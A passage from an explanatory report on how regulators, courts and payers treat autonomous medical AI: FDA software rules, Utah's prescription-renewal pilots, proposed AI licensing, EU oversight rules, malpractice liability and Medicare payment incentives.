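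Clinics that serve poor, rural and minority communities have been slower to get the software, a pattern that *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* calls "AI adoption bias". If clinics whose patients already get the best care install cameras first, an exam that narrows gaps in care within a clinic could still widen them across the country.

Some patients cannot use the exam even where it is available. LumineticsCore is for people with no symptoms and no history of diabetic eye disease. In Bangladesh, fewer than half of the clinic's patients with diabetes were eligible. In a Thai screening programme, a different system rejected between 8% and 39% of images, partly because of poor lighting. Patients who are ineligible or whose images are rejected still need a specialist, so a health system that cut its eye appointments after installing the AI would leave them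 worse off.

People without insurance may benefit least. In the national survey, 36% of them had an eye exam within a year, compared with 76% of insured people. A camera in a primary care clinic cannot help people who can't afford to visit, and those who do visit and test positive may still go without treatment.

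## Who permits, pays for and answers for unsupervised care?

An AI that adjusts drugs safely may still need a clinician's signature because of how regulators, courts and insurers treat it. In spring 2026, neither the FDA nor any state licensing board allowed a fully autonomous AI to practise medicine, according to The Spokesman-Review. Medicare usually bases part of its payment for home monitoring on minutes of staff time, so a clinic can lose money when software does the work. A state that waives its rules or an insurer that wants cheaper care can also push autonomy ahead of the evidence.

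### Medical devices and medical practice

In the United States, the FDA regulates medical devices, including some software, and the states license the people who practise medicine. A blood pressure cuff is a device and choosing a dose is medical practice, so software that chooses a dose could be both.

Doctronic's executives consider their renewal chatbot part of medical practice, which would leave its regulation to the states. They would not tell the Associated Press whether they had asked the FDA for permission. Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks they need it. In *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (2026), he argued that the chatbot is a device under FDA guidance.

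That guidance, the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), supports Bressman's reading, because it counts software that gives treatment recommendations to patients as a device. Software for clinicians is exempt if it meets four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from sensors or diagnostic tests.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms, test results or guidelines.
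3. It gives a clinician recommendations without replacing or directing the clinician's judgment.
4. It lets the clinician independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that the clinician does not have to rely mainly on the software.

A tool might qualify if it showed a doctor several drug options for the patient with readings around 150 over 95, next to the readings and the guideline. Its developer couldn't be certain, because the FDA treats one blood pressure result as medical information and continuous measurements as a pattern, and a week of home readings falls between the two. A tool that recommends only one option may also avoid enforcement if no other option is clinically appropriate and the tool meets the remaining conditions.

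The fourth condition depends on whether the clinician could check the recommendation, regardless of whether anyone does. The FDA denies the exemption to software for urgent decisions because of concern about automation bias when clinicians don't have time to check. But doctors in Biro's experiment missed about two-thirds of the errors in drafts that they were free to check. Software can therefore avoid FDA review because clinicians are able to check its recommendations, even though this safeguard often fails.

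### The FDA's position on AI that prescribes

The FDA has said little about AI that prescribes. A spokesperson told the Associated Press that the agency had not authorised any AI chatbots and wanted to encourage innovation while keeping safety central. The FDA did clear UpDoc, which talks to patients about their insulin, so the statement is accurate only if the agency doesn't count UpDoc as a chatbot.

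In August 2026, the FDA asked for comments on a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The paper proposes judging risk by how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes some of its examples. AI that prescribed antibiotics on its own for confirmed strep throat would be less risky than AI that started clot-dissolving treatment on its own for a stroke. Software that advised a patient on adjusting insulin would rank as high-risk even though it only supplied information.

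Developers would test their products somewhat as medical schools test doctors. They would start with standard tests of knowledge and safety, then move to more realistic checks, which could involve old patient records, actors playing patients or a prospective study. The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards.

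Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices cleared, strongly favours that exchange, partly because large studies can bankrupt a company before it has sold anything. Monitoring also covers more patients than a trial can. But spot checks find rare errors slowly, as the earlier calculation for renewals showed, so the exchange makes more sense for acne cream than for blood thinners.

None of this is policy yet. The FDA says that its discussion paper is not guidance and does not address whether the agency has the legal authority to do what the paper discusses. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers doubt the agency's authority over devices that can do a doctor's job. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the paper doesn't settle which functions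 count as devices, and that formal policy could take years. After an earlier paper on AI in 2019, the main guidance took several years to appear. Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026) reports that the new paper drew hundreds of comments.

### Utah's promise not to enforce its rules

Utah let its pilots begin without changing the law on who may prescribe. A 2024 statute allows the state's AI office to sign a regulatory mitigation agreement with a company if the agency that regulates the profession also signs. The state then relaxes or stops enforcing certain rules for one company and one product. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (Mello, 2026) reports that the state agreed not to enforce its unprofessional conduct laws in Doctronic's case if the company kept to the contract.

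An agreement lasts up to 12 months, and the state can extend it twice, for a maximum of three years. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can end it at any time and for any reason. When an agreement ends, the ordinary rules apply again unless the legislature or the agency has changed them.

Holland & Knight explains that the waiver agreements for the newest pilots affect only enforcement by state agencies. They do not change the standard of care or shield companies and their clinicians from lawsuits. Federal law still applies, including the FDA's authority over devices.

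The AI does not hold a licence. Every prescription goes out under the name and identification number of a licensed physician, who approves either the individual renewal or the protocol that the AI follows. A doctor could therefore be the legal prescriber of a drug for a patient whose case no doctor has seen.

Some people worry about scope creep, in which permission for a simple task gradually extends to riskier ones. Each agreement offers some protection. Doctronic, for example, could not start treating strep throat without new permission. But the programme has already expanded. In January, Utah announced a pilot that could only renew existing prescriptions. In October, it allowed Nolla Health's AI to start acne treatment, although the state had not published results for any renewals that doctors hadn't checked first. Acne creams are a fairly safe next step, but the timing suggests that the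 state is not waiting for evidence from one stage before broadening the programme.

Arizona and Texas had also created AI sandboxes by January 2026, and Wyoming was preparing one, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*. By July, the Associated Press reported that Texas and Wyoming were waiving rules for AI.

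Elsewhere, legislators have tightened the rules. About 40 states have laws on how healthcare providers may use AI in clinical care. *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare* (Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan, 2026) found that states had passed further limits on autonomous clinical decisions that year. A company's product could therefore be allowed in one state and forbidden in another.

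The federal government could override some of these differences. Sheppard Mullin's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* notes that in December 2025 the president ordered agencies to look for state AI laws that conflict with national policy. The law firm thinks Utah's permissive approach fits the order's aims, but a later federal standard could impose different safety requirements.

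### Proposals to license medical AI

Idaho's House Bill 945 and Iowa's HSB 766 would create licences for AI that diagnoses or prescribes without human supervision, according to PYMNTS's *States Move to License AI Doctors as the FDA Steps Back*. Many such bills follow *The AI Medical Services Act* (2026), a template from the Cicero Institute, the think tank Joe Lonsdale founded.

Under the template, the company running the AI would hold the licence, with a separate permission for each level of autonomy. The company would need malpractice cover and would have to tell patients they were dealing with AI. A new state board would have 90 days to decide on a complete application. The board would need a two-thirds majority to restrict what AI may do, and the governor could dismiss its members at any time.

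The Cicero Institute presents the two-thirds rule as protection against doctors who want to keep out competition. Concern about that is reasonable, but the rule would also make it hard to respond to a safety problem, because five of the board's 11 members could block a new restriction that the other six considered necessary.

A federal bill, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, would let AI prescribe without a human's approval in states that allow it. The bill was still in committee in April 2026.

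Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025), in *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, made a more cautious licensing proposal with a fourth author, Ateev Mehrotra. They argue that the FDA's approach works best for a tool with one narrow task, while a generative model can do many things and may combine the work of several companies. Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, sets out how their system would work:

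1. The AI passes national tests for each task it would perform.
2. It works under supervision at an accredited health system, much as a new doctor does in a residency.
3. Its licence lists the tasks, the patients and the degree of autonomy.
4. Each hospital decides which of the licensed tasks to allow and monitors the results.
5. The AI repeats updated tests every year, and regulators can restrict, suspend or revoke the licence.

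Ideally, a new federal board would run the system. The FDA could continue to assess products before launch, and state medical boards could handle discipline. For a dosing tool, this would resemble the staged permission described earlier, except that a public body would set the minimum standard before any hospital applied its own.

Alon Bergman, Ezekiel Emanuel and Robert Wachter have endorsed licensing, especially for AI that works unsupervised. In an editorial on the proposal, *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025) called it a clever thought experiment but said that someone would have to define who is responsible for a licensed AI and that regulators may lack the expertise needed.

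Responsibility seems the harder of the two. If a hospital adapts one company's product, which runs on another company's model, any of the three could introduce a fault. Frequent updates would also strain a system of annual tests. Revoking a licence would still take a dangerous product off the market, but it would deter carelessness only if the penalty fell on a company that could have prevented the harm.

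Bressman accepts that passing an exam would not be enough, since a model can do well on test questions and still invent facts or give erratic answers in practice. Bressman mainly objects that Utah lets companies propose their own benchmarks and start work before anyone has studied the results. Utah says its AI office and the agency regulating the profession must approve those benchmarks, with advice from clinical reviewers. This answers part of the objection but does not create a national standard.

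### Human oversight in the European Union

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop it. AI in a medical device generally counts as high-risk if the device needs an outside safety assessment.

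Article 14 requires oversight that suits the system's risk, autonomy and setting, but it does not require a doctor to approve every dose. A Level 3 dosing tool could therefore comply if trained staff watched it and could stop it. A Level 4 tool with nobody watching would have much more difficulty complying.

The duty does not apply yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk AI to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The later date is for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

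### Liability for one wrong renewal

Suppose a patient takes ibuprofen every day for a sore knee, an AI renews their lisinopril without finding this out, and the combination injures their kidneys. To win a malpractice case in the United States, the patient must generally show that someone responsible for their care fell below the accepted standard and that this caused the injury. In a claim against the developer, the patient might instead argue that the software was defective or came without adequate warnings.

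The table shows who could face a claim at each level of the prescribing ladder. It is a rough guide because state laws differ and courts have decided few cases involving clinical AI.

| Level | Clinician | Hospital or telehealth company | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2: a clinician approves the renewal | The likeliest target, for failing to ask about ibuprofen | Liable for the clinicians it employs, and perhaps for giving them too little time | Possibly, if the software hid or misreported the interaction |
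| 3: the AI renews within limits | The doctor who approved the protocol or whose name is on the prescription | Possibly, for poor testing, monitoring or staffing | A more likely target, because its software made the decision |
| 4: the AI renews without oversight | Perhaps nobody, unless the law requires a named doctor | Possibly, for offering the service | The likeliest target |

Doctronic fits two columns because it both develops the AI and employs the doctors. If a hospital buys its software from a vendor, their contract could shift the cost of a claim from one to the other.

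Bressman and colleagues would shift liability in the same direction as shown in the table. The supervising clinician and institution would be liable for higher-risk tasks under a restricted licence, and developers would be liable for lower-risk tasks that their AI performs with more autonomy. The AMA's October framework would also assign responsibility partly according to who has control.

Existing law may not produce that result. James Hennessy, a healthcare lawyer at Reed Smith quoted in Managed Healthcare Executive's *Agentic AI may take humans out of the loop* (2026), thinks there is too little case law to say how courts will divide the blame. Physicians still answer to their licensing boards. Law360 reports that courts have also done little to settle when a chatbot is a medical device rather than a wellness product, which falls under looser rules.

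Michelle Mello, who studies health law at Stanford, criticised the Utah pilot because Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability for the system. According to a summary of *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, there were also no plans for independent evaluation or for publishing the company's own findings. Utah has since released early results and begun an independent review, and it says that companies in its pilots may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm.

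Utah also requires each company to carry malpractice insurance that explicitly covers harm from AI decisions, or to insure itself. Sheppard Mullin suggests that this requirement may influence how courts and regulators assign responsibility. Insurance also makes injured patients more likely to be paid. Self-insurance protects patients less if the company is a start-up, because one software fault could injure many patients at once and lead to more claims than the company can pay.

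The Cicero template would cap the damages patients could claim for harms such as pain and disability when the company is in the trial programme. The cap would hurt retired patients most, because they have few lost wages to claim, and they are also the people most likely to need several drugs.

### A reviewer who takes the blame

Naming a responsible doctor makes it easier for the patient to find somebody to sue, but that doctor may have had little control over what happened. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they take the blame in place of the system that caused the harm, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash.

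Utah's prescription renewal pilots could eventually leave physicians responsible for renewals that no doctor has checked. If doctors reviewed 10% of 10,000 renewals, the other 9,000 would still go out under a physician's name. That physician would have approved the protocol, so it would be fair to hold them responsible if it left out a question about painkillers. It would be less fair if the protocol included the question but a software update made the AI skip it.

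Having a doctor approve every case doesn't solve the problem of supervision if the doctor has only a few seconds for each one. A hospital that sets the pace of review should share responsibility for what the doctor misses. It could also record how long the doctor had, what the screen showed and whether the doctor had the authority to pause the tool. Those records would help a court distinguish a careless doctor from one who had no real chance to catch the error.

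Despite the uncertainty over liability, patients in Utah's pilots keep their right to sue. John Whyte of the AMA said of some AI health tools for patients that "there's no liability if these tools get things wrong", according to CBS News' *AI, tech leaders are lobbying Trump health officials in a government-run chat*, but that claim is too broad for the Utah pilots. Suing can be expensive, though, because a patient may need expert witnesses and the company's internal records to prove what went wrong.

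### How payment keeps people involved

In 2026, Medicare has one set of billing codes for remote monitoring devices and the readings they send. Another set covers the time that clinicians and their staff spend managing the patient's treatment each month, including at least one live conversation. Medicare pays roughly $50 for the first 20 minutes, and a code introduced in 2026 pays about half as much for the first 10 minutes. The AI's work doesn't count towards these minutes.

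Suppose a nurse spends 20 minutes a month on each of 1,000 patients, and an AI cuts this to eight. Each month, the clinic saves 200 hours of nursing time, worth $12,000 at $60 an hour, but loses about $50,000 because it can no longer bill for managing these patients. It would do better financially to keep the nurse involved for at least ten minutes per patient, whether or not the patients needed it. The billing rule could also do some good, since the nurse might spend the extra time asking about dizziness or missed tablets.

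The incentive is the opposite for prescription renewals. Mello notes that doctors generally earn nothing for renewing a drug when a patient emails them, so a practice loses no income if software handles renewals. This and the lower risk of renewals may help explain why AI was used for them before dose changes.

ACCESS, a ten-year Medicare payment model that began in July 2026, removes the link between payment and the minutes staff spend on a patient. Empirical Health's *The government wants AI doctors* explains that participating organisations receive recurring payments for managing conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, and that the amount depends on whether patients improve.

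ACCESS payments are about $200 to $400 per patient. Empirical Health, which sells AI-based care, considers this too low for an organisation that relies mainly on people. NYU's cardiology monitoring programme cost an estimated $330 per patient, including $172 for a nurse practitioner's time reviewing data. With a payment of $300, a programme with those costs would lose $30 per patient. If AI halved the review time, the cost would fall to $244 and the programme would make $56 per patient. The comparison is approximate because NYU's programme and an ACCESS programme may not provide the same services.

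Paying for results is a better way to reward useful automation, but it creates new risks. Blood pressure tends to fall after an unusually high first reading even without treatment, so Medicare could pay for some improvements that would have happened anyway. An organisation might also prefer patients who are easy to treat, or raise doses too aggressively. Paying for lower blood pressure will not discourage aggressive dosing unless Medicare also counts falls, fainting and kidney injuries.

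ACCESS doesn't give AI permission to act alone. Holland & Knight says ACCESS leaves the rules on who may deliver care, and under what supervision, largely unchanged. A related FDA pilot, TEMPO, lets some digital devices reach patients before full clearance. An organisation could therefore have a strong financial reason to reduce supervision before anyone has shown that doing so is safe.

In July 2026, Medicare also proposed a separate payment category for clinical software. It would cover 21 services from 2027, including AI that reads retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease. Separate payment would help clinics afford the software. But each extra use costs the developer very little, so Holland & Knight warns that a fee for every use could encourage more testing without better results. For eye screening, the fee would be worth paying for patients who would otherwise miss their exam, but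 not for those who had one last month.

### What each view would need

Existing law mostly supports people who want a clinician to approve every action, since states license prescribers and the FDA exempts some software because a clinician can check it. The payment system supports them less. If a prescription renewal requires reassessment, insurers should pay doctors for the time it takes, including when the request arrives by email. Courts would also need to consider whether the reviewer had enough time and information. Otherwise, the reviewer's signature will mainly protect the hospital and the developer.

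Supervising the system requires a legal way to approve a protocol once and let software apply it to many patients. UpDoc's clearance and Utah's rule that a physician can approve through a protocol are both partial models. Whoever chose the limits, changed the software or failed to provide staff for cases the AI escalates would also have to be held responsible. Paying for each patient's results would suit this arrangement better than paying for staff time, if the payment covered monitoring and the nurses who handle the escalated cases.

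Mann and Testa's proposal would need the largest changes for blood pressure drugs. The FDA would have to authorise software that chooses doses without a clinician, and states or Congress would have to let it prescribe. Someone other than a doctor who is responsible in name only would have to accept liability and be able to pay claims. ACCESS could cover some of the cost, but it doesn't grant any of those permissions. Eye screening is much closer to unsupervised use, because the FDA has authorised software that works without a human reader and clinics can already bill for the exam. But AI eye exams were still rare in 2023, so permission and a billing code may not be enough to get a tool into use.
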